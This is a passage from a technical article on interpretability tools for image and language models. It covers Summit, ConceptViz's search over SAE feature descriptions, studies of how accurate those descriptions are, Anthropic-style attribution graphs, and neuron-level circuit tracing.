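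Even so, a network may associate people with tench and still recognize the fish without them. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) revisited the tench example with an ImageNet classifier and new pictures from Google Images.

| New pictures of tench | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Held by a person | 40 of 40 |
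| In a net | 39 of 40 |
| Underwater | 35 of 40 |

If the classifier depended on people, it should have done badly on both of the other groups. But it did almost as well on tench in nets, and recognised most of the underwater tench. Plumb and colleagues conclude that the weakness is specific to underwater pictures. The samples are small, though. If the classifier were equally good at held and underwater tench, all five errors would still fall into one of those two groups about 5% of the time.

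Other models may rely on other parts of the scene. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five models that process both images and text, using possible cues that GPT-4 proposed. For tench, the cue with the largest effect was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for the other two. The gap in accuracy ranged from 5.3 to 22 percentage points.

Because Summit draws one graph per class, it can also leave out neurons that respond to only a small share of the class's images, such as the underwater tench. Suppose 80% of the 1,280 tench photographs show a person and 10% were taken underwater. A hand detector can reach a count of 1,024, but a water detector that ranks among the top neurons only in the underwater photographs can reach at most 128. The water detector will probably not appear in the graph, although it responds to the photographs the network is most likely to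 get wrong.

Plumb and colleagues found the underwater group on a map that had a dot for each tench photograph, coloured by the classifier's confidence. Blocks has a similar window that groups the images of one class by the neurons they activate. For "mushroom", it separates red mushrooms from other kinds. Summit's counts could also be split to make a separate graph for each group of photographs, but someone would first have to find the groups.

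## ConceptViz: search for features instead of scanning them

Summit's users pick from a list of 1,000 classes, but language models have no such list because people can ask them about anything. ConceptViz, a tool from Zhejiang University, lets users type a concept in their own words, such as "superhero", and searches for matching features. It displays SAE features rather than neurons, a choice that researchers still dispute.

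### Longer lists, fewer active items

At first, an SAE makes the display problem worse, because its list of features is usually longer than the layer's own list of numbers. The examples in *ConceptViz* use Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 26 layers. For each token, a layer passes 2,304 numbers to the next, and the SAE rewrites them as 16,384 features, seven times as many. The whole model has 425,984 features. At 10 pixels per cell, a single row showing one layer's features would stretch across 43 large screens.

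These are the shortest lists in their collection. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total and about a million in each of the longest lists. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) went up to 34 million features for one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Longer lists often divide the same concept more finely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, San Francisco has one feature in the list of one million, two in the list of four million and eleven in the list of 34 million.

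But for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, less than 0.001% of the longest list. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models to keep between 10 and 150 features active. A display of one token can therefore leave out almost the whole list and still show every active feature.

The saving shrinks as the text gets longer, because different tokens activate different features. With 100 active features per token, a prompt of 100 tokens could activate up to 10,000 features. Someone who wants to know which features respond to plants in any text, not just one prompt, still has to go through the full list.

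### From a typed concept to a ranked list

ConceptViz searches existing descriptions of features from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Neuronpedia ran 36,864 pieces of text through the model being studied and recorded where each feature was active. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then wrote a short description of each feature based on the texts that activated it most.

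When a user types a concept, another OpenAI model converts it into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. ConceptViz also has embeddings of all the feature descriptions, and it ranks the features by the cosine similarity between their descriptions' embeddings and the query's. The ranking does not use the features' activations.

Suppose a user searches for "plants" in a layer with only three features. The features and scores are invented.

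| What the feature responds to | Its description | Similarity to "plants" |
|---|---|---|
| Names of plants | References to plants and plant-related topics | 0.72 |
| Factories | Mentions of plants and their workers | 0.51 |
| Advice on pruning and watering | Instructions with imperative verbs | 0.17 |

The gardening feature is relevant but comes last because its description covers only the grammar. A better description, such as "gardening advice", might score 0.58 and put it second. In a real list, a score of 0.17 could place it below thousands of other features, so the user would never see it.

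A user who opens the factory feature will notice that it is ranked wrongly as soon as they read the texts that activate it. They won't notice that the gardening feature is also ranked wrongly, because they have no reason to open it.

The wording of the query also matters, since "interest" could mean a hobby or a bank rate. ConceptViz charts the similarity scores of the 2,000 closest descriptions, and GPT-4o suggests other wordings. In one of the paper's usage scenarios, GPT-4o expanded "plant" to "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", and the user accepted the new wording because the scores went up. Part of the increase may have come from the phrasing, since many descriptions also begin with phrases like "words related to" or "references to".

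Each layer has its own SAE, so the user needs to choose one. ConceptViz takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 features that best match the query across all layers, and counts how many come from each SAE. It ranks the SAEs on each count and averages the three ranks. An SAE ranked second, first and first averages 1.33, which is better than the average of 2 for an SAE ranked first, second and third.

This method favours layers with many related features. A layer with five vaguely related features among the top ten would rank above a layer with one feature for exactly the right concept, because that one feature adds only one to each count. The paper doesn't test whether the recommended layer is where the model uses the concept most.

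### A map of descriptions

After choosing an SAE, the user sees its features on a UMAP map. The map highlights the features that match the query and marks the query with a red pin. Thousands of dots would overlap, so ConceptViz groups them into hexagonal bins. An activation atlas also groups points by position, but unlike ConceptViz, it averages their activations. If 16,384 features were spread evenly over 1,000 hexagons, each hexagon would hold about 16, and a feature that differed from its neighbours would be hard to notice until the user zoomed in.

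The tool also sorts the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on the zoom level, and labels each cluster with keywords from its descriptions. It scores each word by multiplying its frequency in the cluster by the logarithm of the total number of clusters divided by the number that contain the word. With 90 clusters, a word found in only three gets a factor of 3.4, while a word found in all 90 gets zero. This keeps widespread words like "references" from becoming labels. Each smaller cluster has a colour close to that of the larger cluster it belongs to, so users can tell where they are as they zoom.

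The map and the clusters use the embeddings of the descriptions, so a feature with a wrong description appears in the wrong part of the map, under the wrong label.

### Checking one feature

Clicking on a feature opens a plot that ranks sample texts in two ways, by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to its description. If the description is good, the two rankings mostly agree and the texts lie near a diagonal line. A text that activates the feature strongly but has little in common with the description may show something the description leaves out.

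In the plant scenario, the user opened feature 983 in layer 4, "references to plants and plant-related topics", and found one such text, which used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word itself, although it is also connected with vegetation.

The plot can also raise false alarms because it compares the description with a whole piece of text, while a feature may respond to a single word in it. For example, a match report containing "has" will strongly activate a feature that responds to that word, even though the report as a whole has little to do with a description about verbs.

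Users can also type their own text and see how strongly the feature responds to each token. They can strengthen or weaken the feature while the model generates text, which researchers call steering. The tool multiplies the feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers from the SAE, by a chosen strength and adds the result to the layer's activations. With activations of (2, 1), a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5, the new activations are (5, 5). A strength of −5 gives (−1, −3).

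The user tried this on feature 983 with the opening of a story about walking into a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced more text about plants, while weakening it moved the story towards feelings and the wider surroundings. A story about a garden is likely to mention plants anyway, so this is a fairly easy test, and a story about a train journey would have been harder.

The user also knew what to look for. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a blind version with 300 features from each of two layers of Gemma-2-9B. A language model was given a feature's description and three sets of texts, one written with that feature strengthened and two with random other features strengthened. Using Neuronpedia's default descriptions, it picked the right set 63% of the time in one layer and 57% in the other, compared with 33% for guessing, so the descriptions do predict the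 effect of steering but are far from reliable.

### Two heroes and twelve students

In the second scenario, the user searched for "superhero" and found feature 6610 in layer 11, which responded strongly to superhero names. The tool can also list features that are active on the same tokens, whatever their descriptions. When the user selected names such as Superman and Batman, most of the features the tool listed belonged to clusters labelled technical, medical or scientific. The user opened one of these, feature 12945, and saw nothing in common among the texts that activated it most.

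Feature 9638, which was close to 6610 on the map, looked more promising. It responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that 9638 is specific to entertainment franchises, while 6610 represents heroes in general. The claim about 6610 holds only if it responds to Hercules and Sun Wukong, but the account of the scenario doesn't include its responses to them.

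Two experts carried out these scenarios. The designers also ran a study with 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated the tool on a five-point scale.

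| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The tool helps me find the SAEs most relevant to my concept | 4.58 |
| The map helps me understand how the features are distributed | 4.50 |
| Typing my own text helps me check a feature | 4.42 |
| Steering lets me see a feature's effect on the output | 4.58 |
| The tool is easy to learn | 4.33 |
| I will use the tool again | 4.67 |

The students liked ConceptViz, though one noticed that its map sometimes mixed relevant and irrelevant features. The designers don't report how many students found a suitable feature for negative emotions or how long they took. They also didn't compare ConceptViz with a simpler tool, such as Neuronpedia's own search. The students had no way of knowing whether they had missed relevant features, so their high ratings don't rule that out.

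### How accurate are the descriptions?

He et al. measured the accuracy of descriptions like the ones ConceptViz searches, but for features in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, a language model wrote ten sentences based only on the description. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest text on record. In a separate test of 50 features, three people read each description and tried to tell which of two similar texts activated the feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average.

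| Source of the descriptions | Successful sentences, layer 20 | Successful sentences, layer 31 | Correct human choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0% | 27.8% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 49.3% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 49.4% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1% | 54.5% | 43.7 |

With the default descriptions, people did about as well as someone who knows the answer for 12 features and guesses the other 38.

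The sentence test is strict, because a text can fit a correct description and still activate the feature only moderately. He and colleagues also ran an easier test that compared five sentences written to match the description with five on unrelated subjects. The matching sentences had the higher average activation for 63% of features in layer 20 and 70% in layer 31. For about a third of the features, text written to fit the default description activated the feature no more strongly on average than unrelated text. A search that relies on such a description is likely to put the feature in the wrong place.

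For example, one feature in layer 31 responds to the programming language Dart, but its default description is about coding and web development in general. A sentence written from that description didn't activate the feature, while a sentence about Dart activated it more strongly than any recorded text. Someone who searched for "Dart" would probably have to look through many other programming features before finding this one.

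Vague descriptions also affect the map. In a sample of 2,000 features from a Llama model, He and colleagues took the 10% of pairs whose directions were least alike and checked how many had descriptions among the 10% most similar. With the default descriptions, 15.9% did, more than the 10% or so expected if descriptions had nothing to do with directions. Opposite directions may sometimes stand for related concepts, which could explain part of the excess. With descriptions written by Claude, the figure fell to 6.7%.

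Stronger describers clearly help, and ConceptViz could use their descriptions without other changes. But some features may have no good description. In *DECODE*, three experts used descriptions from three language models to sort the features of one SAE, the same layer 31 list that He and colleagues sampled. They classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained. They attributed most of the failures to the features themselves, which were active on texts with no common pattern for a better describer to find.

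These percentages are rough, because each expert labelled only about 100 features and a classifier extended their judgments to the other 16,000 or so. Compared with a reference set that one of the tool's designers prepared with help from an AI model, the experts' labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. It is safer to conclude that noisy features are common than to rely on any exact figure, because all three experts also found more noisy features by hand than features with an overlooked pattern.

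Reading the description first, as ConceptViz users do, is risky. One of the three experts read the machine-written descriptions before the texts and later had to reverse three judgments. For one feature, the expert searched the texts for the idea of something "missing" and found few matches, then realised that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed it. The two experts who started with the texts didn't have this problem.

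A tool could score the descriptions automatically and hide features with low scores, but van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the scores for individual features are unstable. They scored about 250 features at a time on different random samples of text from the same collection. On three of the four measures, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, which is less than one feature. A filter based on such scores would hide different features depending on the sample. The averages were much steadier, so figures like those in the table above are more trustworthy than any single feature's score.

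*FADE* (2025) also warns against relying on one measure. It proposes four, including whether the description is clear and whether the feature responds only to the concept described. *SAGE* (2025) tests descriptions while writing them. It proposes several explanations for each feature, tries them on the model and revises them, partly because a description written in one pass can miss a feature's second or third meaning. In the invented example, a few tests with commands unrelated to gardening would show that "instructions with imperative verbs" is too broad.

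### Searching, browsing and looking up text

Search saves a lot of reading. The experts who tested DECODE needed about 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether a feature's descriptions were adequate. At that speed, going through one list of 16,384 features would take over 200 hours. But users find only what they think to search for, as *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also points out.

Browsing can show users related features they would not have searched for. Templeton and colleagues looked at the neighbours of a feature for immunology and found groups for particular diseases, organs and vaccines. Farther away, they found a group for legal and social immunity, which few people interested in the immune system would think to look up. They measured closeness by the features' directions, so a bad description couldn't change a feature's position, but users still need descriptions to identify the features. ConceptViz's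 map allows the same kind of discovery but depends on descriptions both to position features and to identify them.

Researchers disagree about how much of the feature list people should browse. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* presents a tool that arranges all the features in levels, from broad groups to fine ones, because unexpected concepts are hard to find by searching. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) questions whether to display every feature when many are noisy or have several meanings. It starts from a chosen set of words and shows only the features related to them. This gives a cleaner picture, but people must again know in advance what to look for.

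Users can also find features by running text through the model and listing the ones that become active. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page offers this alongside a search of descriptions, and ConceptViz similarly lists features active on the same tokens. The text "Prune the roses in March" would probably bring up the gardening feature from the invented example despite its poor description. The results also include noisy features, such as 12945, so someone still has to go through them.

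None of these methods can find a feature that isn't in the list. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them among the 34 million. They looked by running the names through the model, so poor descriptions alone probably don't explain the gap. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The model may represent some of them with a combination of features. For example, one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, but a search for the city might find neither.

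A feature can have gaps that are missing from its description, even when the description is otherwise accurate. One expert using DECODE found a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. The expert noticed the gap only after comparing the two features side by side.

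## Attribution graphs: keep what affects the model's answer

An attribution graph starts from one answer the model gave to one prompt. The method estimates how much each active feature contributed to that answer, and the graph shows the largest contributors and the connections between them. The rankings in ConceptViz and Summit, by contrast, don't depend on the model's output.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how these graphs are built at Anthropic for two language models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt contains the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The research model completes the acronym with "DAG". A list of active features would show that the model had detected the words "digital" and "analytics", while the graph is meant to show how the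 model used those words to produce the letters.

### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer of a language model usually has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part, which contains the neurons, processes the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues leave attention unchanged and replace the neurons.

An SAE would not be enough for this because it only rewrites the activations at one point in the network, so information would still have to pass through thousands of neurons between one layer's features and the next's. A transcoder predicts the feed-forward part's output from its input, so its features replace the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

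A cross-layer transcoder makes the graph shorter, because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer. In one prompt, the model must name the country that goes with Copenhagen as Croatia goes with Zagreb. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in layer 1, and the average path from prompt to answer falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model does build up its answer through those repeated steps, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

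The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token. When it replaces the neurons, the model's first choice for the next token stays the same on only about half of the test prompts, which exclude very easy ones. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and freeze attention at its values from the original run. These corrections make the output match the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features work the same way as the neurons.

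### From direct effects to total influence

With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation times a fixed weight. The later feature's total input is the sum of all such effects.

Many features affect the answer only through other features, so the program also has to score indirect effects. It takes the absolute value of each contribution and divides it by the total arriving at the same node, so the shares entering each node add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along each path to the answer and adds the products.

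Suppose the answer gets 75% of its input from feature D and 25% from feature E. D gets 40% of its input from feature F, and E gets all of its input from F. F's influence on the answer is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.55. This is higher than E's influence of 0.25, even though F has no direct connection to the answer.

If A is the matrix of all the shares, the sum over paths of every length is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. The program can therefore compute this sum with a single matrix inversion. If the graph includes several possible answers, the program weights each one by its probability.

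Because of the absolute values, a feature that lowers the answer's score counts as much as one that raises it. Features that suppress the answer therefore stay in the graph, whereas Summit's influence score would hide them. But a feature can also rank highly if it raises the answer's score by 3 through one path and lowers it by 3 through another, even though its net effect is zero.

### Cutting the graph down

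A prompt of 20 tokens with 88 active features per token has 1,760 active features, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Not every pair is connected, but Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges (connecting lines).

To prune the graph, the program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the highest until their shares add up to 80%. Here is an invented example with six nodes.

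| Node | Share of influence | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | Keep |
| 2 | 25% | 65% | Keep |
| 3 | 15% | 80% | Keep |
| 4 | 10% | 90% | Remove |
| 5 | 6% | 96% | Remove |
| 6 | 4% | 100% | Remove |

Three nodes remain. The published pseudocode leaves out a node that would take the total past the threshold, so if node 3 had a share of 16%, only the first two would be kept. In a real graph with hundreds of nodes, the node at the threshold has a tiny share, so whether it is kept hardly matters.

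The 80% is a share of the summed influence of all the nodes, not of the answer. An effect that passes through a chain of three features is counted three times in that sum.

Next, the program scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. The two steps typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

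Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. They show the results of using four different node thresholds on another acronym prompt.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors. Going from 95% to 90% removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by only 0.04. The next step removes 82 nodes and lowers it by 0.13, so the default graph explains a fair amount less, but someone can read it in one sitting.

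### Grouping by hand

Many of the surviving nodes do nearly the same thing. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. The acronym uses only the word's first letter, so Ameisen and colleagues combine the three features into one box, which they call a supernode. The finished diagram has a box for each word, boxes for putting each word's first letter in the right place, and a box for producing "DAG".

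Researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar effects or connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The right group depends on the prompt. Three features that belong in one group for one prompt might belong with "computer" in a question about electronics. Some groups also contain features with several meanings, such as one in the Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

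Ameisen and colleagues also leave out features they consider necessary but boring, such as those that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately don't measure how much of the answer the finished diagrams explain, so the completeness of 0.70 in the table describes the graph before anyone simplified it by hand.

### Testing the selected features

To test influence as a score, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each active feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the feature's direct effect on the answer and then its activation. This is good evidence for choosing features by influence if the aim is to explain an answer. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between estimated influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

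They also tested particular explanations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the model got the last digit wrong but kept the approximate size. The new last digit matches 9 + 9, which ends in 8. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, the answer was 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not which digit would replace it.

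Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, reversing a feature is almost certain to have the expected effect on the features it feeds directly. Only effects further along the path test the graph. The researchers also usually reported results for the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

A broader test applied the same disturbance to the original model and the replacement and compared how each changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers, so a short path in the graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

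### What the graph leaves unexplained

Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. One prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It omits the interesting step, which is that the model attended to that name because "Aunt" came before it. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

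Error nodes also leave gaps in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with jumbled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request.

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. If Haiku makes up a fact about someone, a developer needs to know what suppressed those features. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but a developer would need to suspect the problem already to make such a comparison.

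*Circuit Tracing* describes many cases in which missing attention information made the graphs "essentially useless", and attention was not central to its main examples. A developer who tries an arbitrary prompt will probably succeed less often than these examples suggest, though the paper doesn't give the share of prompts for which the graphs provided useful insight.

### Tracing the neurons themselves

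A transcoder also takes a lot of computing time to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, for 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B, and 3,844 hours for 5 million features on Gemma-2-9B. Training is needed only once per model, but it must be done before anyone can draw the first graph.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) skip this step in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and trace circuits in the model's own neurons. A circuit is a small set of nodes and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that circuits made of neurons can be just as small as circuits made of features from public SAEs.

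Earlier comparisons treated the outputs of the feed-forward part as neurons, which is partly why they favoured SAEs. The feed-forward part computes an activation for each neuron and then mixes these into a shorter list of outputs, so each output blends many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations from before the mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients, the method in NeurFlow, needed ten passes back through the network in the tested setup, and its estimates can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one pass. It treats each curved function in the network as multiplication by a fixed number, calculated from the function's values for the current prompt. If a function let through 30% of its input, for example, RelP multiplies by 0.3.

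When the network multiplies two varying numbers, RelP gives each of them half the credit. For example, in 2 × 3 = 6, the output rises by 3 for each unit added to the 2, so the usual calculation gives the 2 a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. The 3 also gets 6, which brings the total to 12, twice the output. Halving both credits gives 3 + 3 = 6, which matches the output.

As in an activation atlas, the attribution is a neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the answer's score changes with it. When the prompt has two versions, RelP multiplies that rate by the difference between the neuron's two activations. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and the rate is 0.4, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8.

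### A circuit for choosing the verb

Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs.

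A good circuit should preserve this gap when every neuron outside it is fixed at its average activation. Suppose the gap is 5 for the full model, 1 with all neurons fixed, and 4.6 with only the circuit active. The circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. The opposite test fixes the circuit and leaves everything else active. If the gap falls to 1.2, the score is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. Arora and colleagues call this second score completeness. Lower is better, whereas higher is better for the completeness score that Ameisen and colleagues use.

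According to the abstract, a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control the model's behaviour, but in the detailed results, near-perfect scores on both tests take about 200. Both numbers are a tiny fraction of the model's 458,752 neurons. The test also ran on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on RelP's simplifications being accurate.

But a circuit with few neurons can still have too many connections to draw. When Arora and colleagues pruned the edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness. The task is also simple, with short sentences and only two possible answers. Because RelP freezes attention when it assigns credit, it can miss neurons whose main role is to direct attention.

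### From Dallas to Austin

The second test has more steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

They kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. Unlike the 80% rule, this rule applies to each neuron separately. In the six-node example above, a minimum share of 5% would keep five nodes instead of three. If 1,000 neurons each had a share of 0.1%, the 0.5% rule would keep none of them, while the 80% rule would keep 800.

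For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed. Arora and colleagues then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The groups match the ones Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoder features in a different model, which suggests that the steps are real and don't just come from the choice of unit. When Arora and colleagues strengthened or reversed each of the six groups, all but the state group changed the model's first choice. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

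Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can be worth displaying.

The last step of the selection, from 257 neurons to 23, is less convincing because it was based on readability rather than attribution. A neuron with a large effect but a vague description would be left out of the diagram. The labels are also imprecise. According to the automatic descriptions, one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons to read easily, and they have since built an automated system for grouping and describing them.

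### Neurons or features?

Researchers moved from neurons to features largely because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap reconsider this by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

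One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds the word "John" in answers about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description covers only when the neuron fires and doesn't mention John. In an attribution graph, a label such as "say John" would be much more useful.

The finding is about what a neuron contributes at one moment, so the same neuron could still contribute different concepts to different prompts. This does little harm in a graph of a single prompt, as long as the label fits that prompt. It matters more for a search tool like ConceptViz, where one description has to cover every use of the neuron.

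In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the company Goodfire, Cammarata makes a broader claim, which he calls a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence for arbitrary mixing. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he thinks it detects the pointed shape they share. When researchers first studied that network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, which Cammarata blames on the architecture and weak tools. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

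Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything*. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but thezvi cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

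Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also worries that a neuron with an obvious meaning could play a different role in combination with others. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neurons can be described concisely, but it includes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes, a detail that a short label would probably leave out.

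Features still have advantages over neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that features were easier to interpret and produced better graphs. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team selected neurons by activation instead of tracing their effects, so the comparison doesn't show how well neurons would do with a good selection rule. Arora's team compared neurons with SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, so their results don't show how neurons compare with cross-layer features either. Cross-layer features do have the benefit of shorter paths, because a graph of neurons can repeat the same information in every layer.

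For a single prompt in a model without a transcoder, neurons are now the better starting point. They need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction errors, and small groups of them clearly control some behaviours. Ameisen and colleagues expect graphs of raw neurons to be useful. If a good transcoder already exists, its graph may be easier to read, but neither team reports testing which kind of graph people understand better.

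### Using a language model to shorten the graph

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) explains why each attention head (a unit that chooses which tokens to read from) focuses on a particular token, whereas the other graphs hold that focus fixed. The nodes in its graphs are heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and each edge is a signal that helped direct a head's attention. The method doesn't trace what made a feed-forward block send its signal, so it misses the steps that a graph of neurons would show.

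The program finds the signals by removing those that contribute most until the head's attention to the token falls below a cut-off. In the main experiments, the cut-off is 2.5 times the share each token would get if the head divided its attention equally among the tokens it could read from. With 20 tokens, an equal share is 5%, so the cut-off is 12.5%.

In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". For Gemma-2-2B, the average graph has 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for an earlier version of the method. A graph with 87 nodes is small enough to draw but still slow to read.

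Franco and colleagues' viewer lets users adjust a threshold to remove weak edges and hide nodes that no longer connect to the output. Clicking an edge shows its strength, a language model's description of its signal, and the texts in which that signal was strongest. These texts are important because many descriptions are unreliable. In an automated test, the description fitted a signal's strongest examples significantly better than random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

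For the paper's diagrams, the team gave Claude the graph and its edge descriptions, and Claude helped produce a shorter version with the most salient paths. This could save much of the manual work that Ameisen and colleagues describe. But unlike a threshold on edge strength, which always removes the same edges, a language model might choose different paths on another run. It might also choose paths with clear descriptions over stronger ones that are harder to explain, as people might.

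With the full graph, a user can check the summary by looking up each path, seeing whether the summary omitted stronger ones, and reading the original examples. The best test would be to remove the signals that Claude selected and see whether this changes the answer more than removing the same number of other signals does.

### One graph per prompt

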